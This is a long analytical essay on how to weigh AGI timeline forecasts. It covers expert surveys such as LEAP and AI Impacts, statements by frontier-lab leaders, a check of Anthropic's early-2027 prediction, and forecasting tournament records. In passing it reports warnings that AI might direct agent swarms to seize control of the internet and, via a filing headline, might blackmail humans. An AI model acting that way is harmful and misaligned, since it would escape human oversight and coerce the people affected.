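The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to question the same people repeatedly for three years. This makes it easier to tell whether a shift in the results comes from changed opinions or from different respondents. The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, describes a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, with members of the public for comparison. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. According to the panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts disagree widely with one another but generally expect less AI progress than the leaders of frontier labs do.

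The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's AGI forecasts, collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. These are much more recent than the AI Impacts answers, and their milestone is closer to what most people mean by AGI. The milestone is a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

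Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that such a system existed. They then said when this would happen if it did. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and, if it happened, a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

It is tempting to report 2050 as the experts' median for AGI, but that date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree on AGI this century. To get an unconditional median, we need the year t at which the whole probability reaches 50%. If F(t) is the chance of AGI by year t, given that it comes before 2100, then:

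0.8 × F(t) = 0.5, so F(t) = 0.625

The panel's curve reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. Accounting for the excluded 20% means multiplying these probabilities by 0.8, so the overall chance reaches 50% when the curve reaches 62.5%. A straight line between the two points puts that at about 2057. The same adjustment turns the curve's 25% chance by 2039 into 20%. The curve may bend between the reported points, so 2057 is approximate, but ignoring the excluded 20% would put the experts' median about seven years too early.

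Even 2057 may not be the median expert's date, because the Institute took the median of each answer separately. Suppose a panel has three members. Ana gives AGI a 95% chance this century and a median arrival date of 2035 if it comes. Ben says 80% and 2070, and Carla says 40% and 2050. The median probability is Ben's 80% and the median date is Carla's 2050, so the published pair wouldn't match any member's answers.

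Ana's own unconditional median is soon after 2035, and Ben's is some time after 2070. Carla thinks AGI this century is less likely than not, so her median is after 2100, if she has one. The middle date is Ben's, which is much later than the 2057 we would get from the published figures. With other answers, the published figures could give a date that is too late instead of too early. We would need the individual responses to know which is true for LEAP.

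### Forecasting what a panel will say

The AGI question is about the panel's future opinion, and this kind of question caused an argument in 2025. In LEAP's first wave, the Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked panellists what percentage of LEAP's members would, at that date, choose each scenario as the closest to reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the Institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

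Critics on the EA Forum objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. If a pollster expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning could be 90%. Similarly, a panellist who says that 23% of her colleagues will choose "rapid" may be almost certain of that figure or guessing, and her answer looks the same either way. The question is even harder to answer for someone who thinks there is a 51% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone would choose "rapid" and a 49% chance of almost no progress. She could defend answering 51%, as the expected share, or 100%, as the most likely share.

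A researcher at the Forecasting Research Institute defended the format by saying that it lets the Institute reward accurate answers to a question that has no objective resolution. The panel can vote in 2030, whereas nobody will officially announce that progress was rapid. That is an advantage, but it doesn't turn a predicted vote into a probability. By early December 2025 the Institute had revised both the report and the launch post to describe the answers as predictions of what panellists will say. The blogger titotal, who had helped persuade the Institute to make the change, published a full analysis of the problem soon afterwards.

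Another criticism was that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including AI able to handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, as well as household robots that could load a dishwasher. Panellists who expected less had no lower option. The Institute's researcher replied that they could still choose "slow" as the best match. That is a fair reading of the question, but a scenario's name and position among the options may influence what people consider normal progress.

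The 2026 AGI question avoids the confusion between votes and probabilities. The Institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, so an answer of 80% means an 80% chance. But the panel may not recognise AGI until some time after it arrives. A panellist who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks her colleagues will argue about it for five years should answer 2050. Experts already disagree about whether today's systems count and could well take some years to reach a majority, so LEAP's dates are probably a little late as forecasts of AGI itself.

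### Whether current methods are enough

Some surveys cover how AGI might be reached but not when. In a survey for the 2025 presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, 76% of 475 respondents said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. People often cite this result as evidence for long timelines, and it does count against forecasts that assume larger versions of existing systems will be enough. But it doesn't show how long researchers think the missing ideas will take to find, or whether they would count the training methods of the past two years as a current approach.

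A smaller poll shows that researchers can doubt current methods and still expect AGI soon. In October 2026 the technology news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 52.4% said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4% were confident that current methods were sufficient. Yet 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and another 19.4% within three to five years, for a total of 66%.

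Since 66% and 52.4% add up to more than 100%, at least 18% of the sample must be in both groups if everyone answered both questions. Unless some of them contradicted themselves, these respondents believe that AGI needs a breakthrough and that the breakthrough will come within five years. Forecasters therefore can't assume that a researcher who doubts scaling expects AGI to come late.

The Cybernews poll is also the only survey here whose typical answer is close to 2032 or earlier. It is recent, but 103 people is a small sample. Its definition of AGI is also easier to satisfy, because a system must do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, but need not beat the best tenth of professionals in every occupation. The poll shouldn't get the same weight as 1,580 responses, but it suggests that some of the remaining gap between researchers' and laboratories'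 forecasts comes from definitions and old data.

### Which way the surveys push

Whether deferring to these surveys lengthens or shortens a forecaster's timeline depends on their initial forecast. The table compares each result with a forecast centred on 2030 and one centred on 2070, taking the dates at face value.

| Result | Middle date | Effect on a 2030 forecast | Effect on a 2070 forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
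| AI Impacts 2024, HLMI | 2042 | Later | Earlier |
| AI Impacts 2024, full automation of labour | 2098 | Later | Later |
| Adamczewski's reanalysis of 2023 | Between 2048 and 2103 | Later | Little change |
| LEAP 2026, AGI | About 2057 | Later | Earlier |
| Cybernews 2026, AGI | Within three to five years | Little change | Earlier |

Surveys have a reputation for lengthening timelines mostly because so many of the people who consult them start out expecting AGI around 2030. Someone who expected AGI in the next century would instead shorten their timeline in response to HLMI and LEAP, the two results that have a milestone close to AGI and either a large sample or recent answers. Only the occupation question would clearly push a forecast of 2070 later, and its meaning is the hardest to pin down.

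The forecaster who expects AGI in 2032 may disagree with the survey respondents less than it appears, because HLMI includes physical tasks. If she thinks robots will take ten years longer than AI office workers, she can expect HLMI in 2042 and still expect AGI in 2032. The 2023 respondents also gave some probability to early dates. They put the chance of HLMI at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, and a straight line between those points gives about 20% by 2032.

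She can't explain LEAP's result in the same way, because its milestone leaves out physical work. The panel's figures imply about a 20% chance of reaching it by 2039, and she thinks AGI is more likely than not by then. The high standard of performance and the delay before a majority agrees might explain several years of the difference, but they would have to explain about 25 years to remove it. So LEAP gives her a stronger reason to lengthen her timeline than the AI Impacts surveys do, although people quote it less often.

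### Do the respondents know enough to defer to?

The usual objection to relying on these surveys is that most respondents have never thought much about when AGI will arrive. They are experts in fields like computer vision or optimisation, and they fill in a long questionnaire between other tasks. AI Impacts was aware of this problem from the start, since the 2016 questionnaire asked respondents how much they had thought about when HLMI would arrive.

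The framing effects are strong evidence for the objection. If researchers had worked out a view of when machines could do all human work, replacing "task" with "occupation" shouldn't move it by half a century. Their answers on other subjects can also seem inconsistent. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, found it contradictory that many respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction without reporting extreme concern about AI. Some forecasts of specific achievements have also been unstable. In 2016 researchers gave even odds that AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, and three years later the researchers surveyed in *Forecasting AI Progress* said 2034. This revision may have been a sensible response to new evidence, since language models had improved a great deal in the meantime.

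Defenders of surveys reply that researchers know the technical obstacles. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, counts researchers' direct knowledge of progress and its difficulties as the main strength of surveys. Someone who has spent ten years teaching robots to handle soft objects knows which problems remain unsolved after repeated attempts, and a forecaster who works from charts of computing power may never have heard of them. Respondents' dates also moved much more after the release of ChatGPT than in the six years before, which wouldn't happen if researchers ignored events and gave the same vague number every time.

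This reply has merit, but a researcher may be right that current systems fail at something and still have no idea whether it will take two years or thirty to fix. LEAP's experts face the same difficulty even though they forecast regularly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

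The surveys therefore give the forecaster a better reason to widen her distribution than to replace her median. If three-quarters of AI researchers doubt that current methods will be enough, she should be uneasy about a forecast that leaves little chance of AGI arriving after 2040. Adding probability to the years after 2040 will also move her median somewhat later. But 2042 and 2057 depend so much on the wording of the questions and the method of combining answers that she has little reason to adopt either as her median.

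Who responds can also bias the surveys, in either direction. People who work on AI may be more optimistic about it than equally knowledgeable outsiders, which would make the surveys' dates too early. Low response rates could add to this if enthusiasts are more willing to respond, although Grace and colleagues found that most groups they could compare had replied at similar rates in 2023. But AI Impacts' researchers think the 2024 sample probably includes too few people from frontier companies, which Portfolio attributes to those companies publishing less at the venues AI Impacts used. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from academia and frontier companies for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth. A survey that reached more people at frontier companies would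 probably have produced an earlier date.

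## What people close to frontier laboratories say, and why they tend to shorten timelines

A forecaster has to piece together the views of people at frontier laboratories from interviews, essays and company documents, which address different questions and often give no probabilities. Most of the dates in these sources are earlier than her 2032, but some aren't really forecasts.

### What laboratory leaders have said

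The Forecasting Research Institute collected several leaders' statements to compare with its own panel. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. The same month Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious. In August 2025 he said AI with all the cognitive capabilities humans have was five to ten years away (roughly 2030 to 2035), possibly at the lower end. The forecaster's timeline would hardly change if she deferred only to Hassabis.

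More recently, in June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "powerful AI" was likely if scaling laws, the pattern in which more computing power yields more capable models, held for another year or two. By powerful AI he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks and to run as millions of copies. That suggests mid-2027 to mid-2028 if the scaling laws hold, but he doesn't give a probability that they will. A reader who thinks they have a 75% chance of holding, and takes "likely" to mean 70%, would put the chance that they hold and lead to powerful AI at just over 50%.

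*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he also warned in September that AI might become able, in the next six to twelve months, to direct a swarm of agents to seize control of the whole internet. This is not a forecast of when AGI will arrive, because he was describing one dangerous ability and said only that it was possible.

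OpenAI's best-known date is its goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced in autumn 2025. He called the company's dates internal goals and said OpenAI might be quite wrong about them. Ryan Greenblatt, who quotes him in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, finds it unclear how much of the statement is forecast and how much is ambition. People often repeat the date as a prediction, and in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo and his colleagues count OpenAI's 2028 among the most bullish views of when AGI will come.

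A goal still carries some information, since a company is unlikely to organise its research around a date it considers impossible. How much it tells us depends on how often the company expects to meet its goals. If OpenAI sets targets it expects to hit a third of the time, March 2028 is the 33rd percentile of its forecast, and its median is later.

| Speaker | Date of statement | Milestone | Timing |
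| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI | "Probably" by January 2029 |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Powerful AI | Expected in late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | All human cognitive capabilities | Five to ten years |
| Pachocki, OpenAI | Autumn 2025 | Automated AI researcher | Goal of March 2028 |
| Clark, Anthropic | 2026 | AI research and development without humans | 60% by the end of 2028 |
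| Amodei, Anthropic | June 2026 | Powerful AI | Likely if scaling laws hold for another year or two |

Jack Clark gives a 60% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028, which suggests that his timeline has lengthened. Greenblatt notes that in September 2025 Clark confirmed that Anthropic still expected very capable AI by around early 2027. Such AI could presumably do AI research without human help. If Clark still gave it an even chance of arriving by early 2027, his 60% would add only ten percentage points for nearly two more years of progress, which would be strange.

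Other people who know these companies well expect slower progress. Greenblatt knew of nobody at Anthropic besides Amodei and Clark with timelines as short as early 2027, though he thought many of their colleagues' timelines were only somewhat longer. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who has since left, told Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was still about a decade away. The French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence at all.

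### Industry staff on the LEAP panel

If working in the industry led people to expect AGI sooner, through knowledge or bias, industry staff on the LEAP panel should forecast faster progress than other experts. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the panel's experts by occupation on questions from the first three waves in 2025, and found no sign that industry staff as a group expected faster progress than economists did. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons were statistically significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 20, and the Institute reasonably treats 32 as close to that because the same people answered many related questions.

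This is weak evidence about frontier laboratories, because only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If all 20 gave earlier dates for some milestone than the other 56 did, the industry median would fall between the 18th and 19th earliest dates among the 56, about a third of the way through them. A test on groups of this size could easily miss that shift. The comparison is evidence against the idea that everyone in the AI business is an enthusiast, but laboratory staff could still differ a lot from everyone else.

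### How much an early look is worth

Insiders arguably deserve extra weight because they see unreleased models, unpublished research results and spending plans. This access is not a decisive advantage, because anyone who follows public trends already expects the next model to be better than the last.

An engineer at a frontier lab may test a model six months before its release. When the AI Futures Project published its forecasting model in December 2025, METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete at a given reliability, had recently been doubling about every four months. At that pace, the engineer's model should have a time horizon about 2.8 times as long as the best public model's. The engineer may be amazed, but a forecaster who extrapolated the trend has already allowed for that improvement and would learn something new only if the model were above or below the trend.

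Suppose its horizon is four times as long. If this is a one-off jump, AI is half a doubling ahead of schedule, and the engineer should move her date earlier by about two months. But if the doubling time has fallen permanently from four months to three, and AGI needs nine more doublings beyond the public model, it will arrive after 27 months instead of 36. She can't tell from one model which of these has happened.

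Insiders' advantage is greatest for questions about the next year or so, such as whether a new training method works or whether AI will soon take over most programming at their company. For AGI in the 2030s, their evidence matters mainly if it shows that the trend is changing. It has little bearing on whether governments will restrict AI or how long robots will take to develop.

### What to infer from a secret

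Sometimes an outsider learns that private evidence exists without learning what it is. On 30 December 2025 Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote in the AI Futures Project's post that some private information had pushed him towards somewhat shorter timelines. Other considerations, including a general wish to err on the side of caution, pushed him towards longer ones. He kept his median the same but gave more probability to both very early and very late dates.

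A forecaster who already defers to Kokotajlo has no reason to adjust for this information, because his published forecast includes it. One who doesn't defer to him can treat it as mild evidence for an earlier date. But Kokotajlo knew the secret and didn't change his median, so it would be odd for someone who doesn't know it to change theirs much. Such reports may also be selective, because people who hear about an exciting result may be more eager to hint at it than people who hear about a disappointing one.

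Kokotajlo added that he planned to revisit the question within a few months and expected to shift his estimate somewhat earlier. Taken literally, this is a mistake, because if he expected his future estimate to be earlier on average, he should have changed his current one at once. He may have meant that a small shift to an earlier date was likely and a large shift to a later date was possible, which would be consistent. He did later bring forward his date for the automated coder, but a lot of public evidence had appeared by then, and outsiders can't separate its effect from that of the secret.

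### What the laboratories now publish

Spending plans are much less secret than they were. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026, and its prospectus describes its largest contracts for computing power. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) lists at least $110 billion for Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI under terms running into 2029. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post on the blog thezvi, puts the company's total commitments at roughly $800 billion. Forecasters can now use these numbers in their timeline models without having contacts at Anthropic.

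Companies have also released some measurements of their models and staff. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, in November 2026 OpenAI published how its models' perplexity had improved over time during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI asked other companies to publish the same figures. If they do, outsiders will be able to see whether the underlying models are improving faster or slower than before, which is the insider knowledge that matters most for longer forecasts.

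These publications narrow the gap between what insiders and outsiders know, but they don't close it. A history of perplexity doesn't reveal a research idea that worked last week, and nobody can reliably infer from perplexity whether a model can do a job. The companies also choose what to measure and when to publish it. But an outsider who reads the publications carefully probably lacks only the last few months of evidence, and she already knows some of what an insider would have told her.

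### Money, recruitment and belief

The usual reason for giving insiders' forecasts less weight is that predicting AGI soon is good for business. A company that expects to build AGI in two years is more appealing to investors, and to young researchers choosing where to work, than one that expects to take twenty. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a remark in *The Economist* that some of the grandest claims about AI may be made "with at least one eye on marketing."

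Anthropic's listing increased its financial incentive to predict rapid progress. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts the company's expected value at more than $1 trillion, which depends on AI continuing to spread. In a video for prospective investors on 10 November, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be relics of the past in less than a decade, according to the Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*. He may well believe it, but a forecast made in a sales presentation deserves less weight. Anthropic had gone public by early December, and TechRadar, in *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, expected OpenAI to follow in 2027, so this incentive won't go away.

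Sceptics can overstate the publicity motive, though. A company interested only in publicity would do better to promise something vaguer, because everyone can see when a precise, early date is missed. Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, said in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, and even Kokotajlo didn't think AGI had arrived by then.

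Companies can also have reasons to understate what they expect. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger of AI in its prospectus because it wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. He also interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core business plan depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. A company in that position wants investors to believe that the technology is close and manageable. Its incentives therefore distort its tone more predictably than they distort its timelines.

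The risks listed in a prospectus aren't much use as forecasts either, because lawyers have good reason to include things that probably won't happen. Anthropic told investors that near-future models could substantially automate AI development, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. But Jay Ritter, a finance professor quoted by CBS News, notes that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

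### How sincere people can be biased as a group

Even if everyone at a laboratory is honest and reasons well, the average date they predict for AGI may still be too early, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to want to work there.

In a hypothetical group of 900 equally well-informed researchers, a third expect AGI in 2030, a third in 2040 and a third in 2050, for an average of 2040. Those who expect it soonest are the most eager to join a frontier laboratory, and 30% of them do, compared with 10% of the middle group and 2% of the late group. The laboratories then employ 90 people who say 2030, 30 who say 2040 and 6 who say 2050. Their average is about 2033, seven years earlier than the whole group's, although nobody has learned anything new or lied.

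Interviewing more staff won't help, because the bias comes from who works there. The 774 researchers who stayed away are a biased sample too, but their average is only about a year late because they make up most of the population. If the forecaster knew the three rates of joining, she could correct the bias by giving more weight to the staff with late dates. Nobody knows the real rates, and they have probably changed as the companies have grown and salaries have risen.

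The selection of people who expect dramatic AI progress can begin long before they have inside information. Amodei told a friend in 2007 that the Singularity, when AI surpasses the human brain, would arrive by 2040, according to a *New York Times* report relayed in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mind-Merging With Machines By 2040 Was Reportedly Once The Plan*. This makes it hard to believe that he invented his views to attract investors. But his present confidence can't all come from a laboratory's evidence, because he expected dramatic progress years before he had any.

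After people join a lab, their colleagues may push them toward even shorter timelines. Someone who predicts AGI in 2045 has to defend that date to coworkers, while someone who predicts 2028 doesn't. Staff who stop believing in the project may also leave. People who speak publicly for a company have usually been through more of this filtering than the average engineer.

Believers can reply that the selection favours good judgement. Ten years ago, joining a laboratory that hoped to build AGI meant betting a career on rapid progress, and the progress came. If people who expected it were more likely to join because they understood the technology better, then the early third in the example may be right. The example doesn't rule this out, but it shows that the forecaster should expect an early average among laboratory staff whether or not they know more than other people, so she can't tell from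 the average alone whether they do.

### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

One laboratory forecast is now specific and old enough to compare with what happened. In March 2025, Anthropic sent the White House recommendations for a national AI plan. In a blog post about them, the company wrote that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, citing Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*.

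Greenblatt's analysis for Redwood Research found the other two documents less definite. In the essay, Amodei wrote only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. The recommendations put its arrival at "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". They also state that it will be built during the current administration, which Greenblatt reads as perhaps an 80% chance by January 2029. Someone deferring to Anthropic could therefore have taken its probability for early 2027 to be anything from about 25% to well over 50%, depending on which passage they read. Greenblatt assumed about 50%.

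He began his analysis, published in November 2025, by deciding what would count as success. He thought AI that fitted Amodei's description should be able to automate almost all of AI research and development, almost all of the remote parts of scientific research at most companies or laboratories in most relevant fields, and the vast majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely. If AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast would have failed.

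That left a long wait, so Greenblatt worked backwards to find out what should happen first. He borrowed the sequence of events in *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's scenario, because he thought Amodei expected a similar acceleration as AI took over AI research. In the scenario, AI reaches roughly the right level in September 2027. Greenblatt judged that by October 2025 the real world was about four months behind, where the scenario had been in June 2025. The scenario takes 27 months from that point, but a date of March 2027 left only about 17, so he compressed the remaining events into about 60% of the time.

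| Date | What should have happened if powerful AI arrives in March 2027 |
| --- | --- |
| March 2026 | Research engineers work as if 1.8 times as fast, and AI usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Engineers are almost 3 times as fast, and AI usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | Engineers are about 5 times as fast, and AI usually completes tasks that take many months |
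| December 2026 | AI can do virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI can do virtually all AI research and development |

Anthropic never endorsed these milestones, and a sudden breakthrough could in principle make up for missing them. Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. His main reason was that, if METR's trend continued, AI would be able to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and he expected it to do worse on ordinary work inside a company than on METR's tests. He thought breakthroughs large enough to break the trend happened closer to once a decade than once every couple of years. He guessed that December 2026 would look roughly like the March row of the table.

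### What happened in 2026

Progress on METR's tests was faster than Greenblatt had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May 2026 METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which could complete tasks of three hours and six minutes with 80% success. On trend, AI would have reached that level in December, more than seven months later.

Mythos was still well behind the schedule for powerful AI in March 2027, which required AI to succeed by June 2026 on the vast majority of tasks that take an engineer a day or two. Greenblatt guessed that the tasks AI could complete half the time were only about half as long inside a company as on METR's tests. If the same ratio holds at an 80% success rate, Mythos could handle company tasks of about an hour and a half. Reaching eight hours would take between two and three doublings, or nine to ten months at the recent pace. Anthropic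 may have had better models in private, but a lead that large over Mythos would be surprising.

Evidence from later in the year is less precise, and nobody has published a good measurement of how much faster research engineers now work. In the same newsletter, Mowshowitz mentions a user, Eli Tyre, who had spent 70 hours building software with Claude and asked an Anthropic model how long the work would once have taken. It estimated at least 7,000 hours. But an AI's estimate of its own usefulness isn't a measurement, and personal projects are easier than work on a large company's code. In late October CBS News wrote that AI wasn't yet capable of recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic was still saying that near-future models could substantially automate AI development. AI had therefore probably not taken over virtually all research engineering by December, although Anthropic's prospectus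 is an imperfect guide because the company wants to sound normal.

Amodei's forecast has done much better in mathematics. His description of powerful AI includes proving unsolved theorems, and in November Mowshowitz reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. It is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and LEAP's median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. If the proof stands, the laboratory leaders judged AI's progress in mathematics much better than the typical expert did. But Amodei also expected powerful AI to write extremely good novels, and Mowshowitz finds that AI is still remarkably bad at writing. The forecast could still succeed because early 2027 hasn't arrived, but AI would have to improve very quickly over the next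 several months.

### Amodei's prediction about code

Amodei also made a shorter-range prediction in March 2025, that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The first deadline passed in September 2025. Soon afterwards, Greenblatt thought the prediction hadn't come true, though he found the details complicated.

By June 2026 Amodei was writing that AI produced most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that month, reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is self-reported, comes from a company that uses AI more than almost anyone, and still seems to fall short of 90% eight months after Amodei's deadline. But a prediction in early 2025 that the share would stay below 20% would have been much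 further off than his.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how close AGI is. Greenblatt points out that in late 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of Anthropic's code, some of the company's employees reported working only 20% to 40% faster. Engineers still had to decide what to build and check that it worked. A forecaster who assumed that AI writing 90% of code meant engineering was 90% of the way to being automated would have made a bigger mistake than Amodei, whose prediction was off by a few months.

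### How far to revise

Greenblatt wrote in advance that if progress in 2026 was faster than he expected but slower than the schedule for March 2027, he would shorten his timelines and Anthropic should lengthen its. This seems to be roughly what happened. Amodei's June statement points to mid-2027 at the earliest, already a little later than Anthropic's original date.

The forecaster shouldn't lose all faith in laboratory leaders if early 2027 passes without powerful AI, because an event with a 50% chance fails to happen half the time. Suppose she thinks Anthropic's estimate of 50% and Greenblatt's of 6% are equally likely to be right. A miss has a 50% chance if Anthropic is right and a 94% chance if Greenblatt is, so it should reduce her confidence in Anthropic's estimate from 50% to about 35%. If powerful AI did arrive on time, her confidence should rise to about 89%.

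## How well researchers and forecasters have predicted AI progress

Researchers and superforecasters have made many predictions about when AI would reach smaller milestones, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to show whether they tend to be too early or too late. A forecaster can use this record to decide whether to adjust these groups' AGI dates before moving her own towards them.

### The tournament of 2022

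From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Eighty superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change. They discussed their forecasts in teams and could earn rewards for accuracy and for explanations that helped others forecast well. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group gave to four results in AI.

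| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts and the superforecasters both expected much slower progress than there was, but the experts did better, giving all four results probabilities between 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. Much the same improvement in language models lay behind all four results. Treating them as a single surprise gives odds of something like three to one in favour of the experts' view of AI, whereas multiplying the ratios, as if the results were independent, would give about 65 to 1. Odds of three to one are a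 reason to trust the experts more on AI, though not a very strong one.

Specialists may also tend to expect progress in their own field. Climate experts predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts' forecasts for the price of green hydrogen were also less accurate than the superforecasters', again because the experts were more optimistic. Someone who always expects fast progress will seem perceptive when progress is fast, so we can't tell from the AI results alone whether the AI experts understood the technology better.

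Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The Institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have worked badly for AI benchmarks. The median of many participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

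### Five experts on AGI

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) summarises the tournament's long-range forecasts about AI. Participants predicted the date of "advanced AI", defined as a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The median superforecaster said 2060 and the median AI expert said 2046. Participants also predicted when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050, while AI experts gave 9% and 46%.

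Only nine AI experts answered the first question and five the second. In a group of five, the median is one person's forecast, and a single person can greatly change the spread. The standard deviation of the experts' forecasts about Bostrom roughly tripled during the tournament. That would be remarkable in a large group, but one person changing their forecast could easily cause it in a group of five.

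The superforecasters' sample was larger, but their answers depended heavily on the question. In a follow-up survey, 78 of them gave a median 13% chance of AGI by 2070, meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy to a similar degree. Linear interpolation between the tournament's answers for 2050 and 2100 gives about a 42% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2070. The definitions differ and the follow-up offered no rewards, but the follow-up's answers also looked inconsistent with each other under its own definition. About 26% of superforecasters put AGI by 2070 at even odds or better, yet 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years. Like the AI researchers in other surveys, the superforecasters seem to have had no settled view.

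The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the tournament's early questions and their estimates of long-term risks, such as human extinction, so early accuracy didn't help to choose between those estimates. The comparison didn't include dates for AGI, so accuracy might still be linked to those. Discussion didn't settle the disagreement about risk either, since neither side materially changed the other's mind in four months, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

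### Specialists against skilled forecasters

The general case for superforecasters comes from research that began with doubts about specialists. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), Harford recounts that Philip Tetlock was struck in the 1980s by how fundamentally eminent analysts disagreed about the cold war. Tournaments later identified superforecasters, people who forecast much better than most. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

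That is a large advantage, but a forecaster choosing between 2032 and 2045 needs someone who can forecast accurately 2,000 days or more ahead, and can do so for AI. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an automated forecasting system, notes that experts are often poor forecasters in their own subject, and that superforecasters' ability in one domain doesn't necessarily transfer to another.

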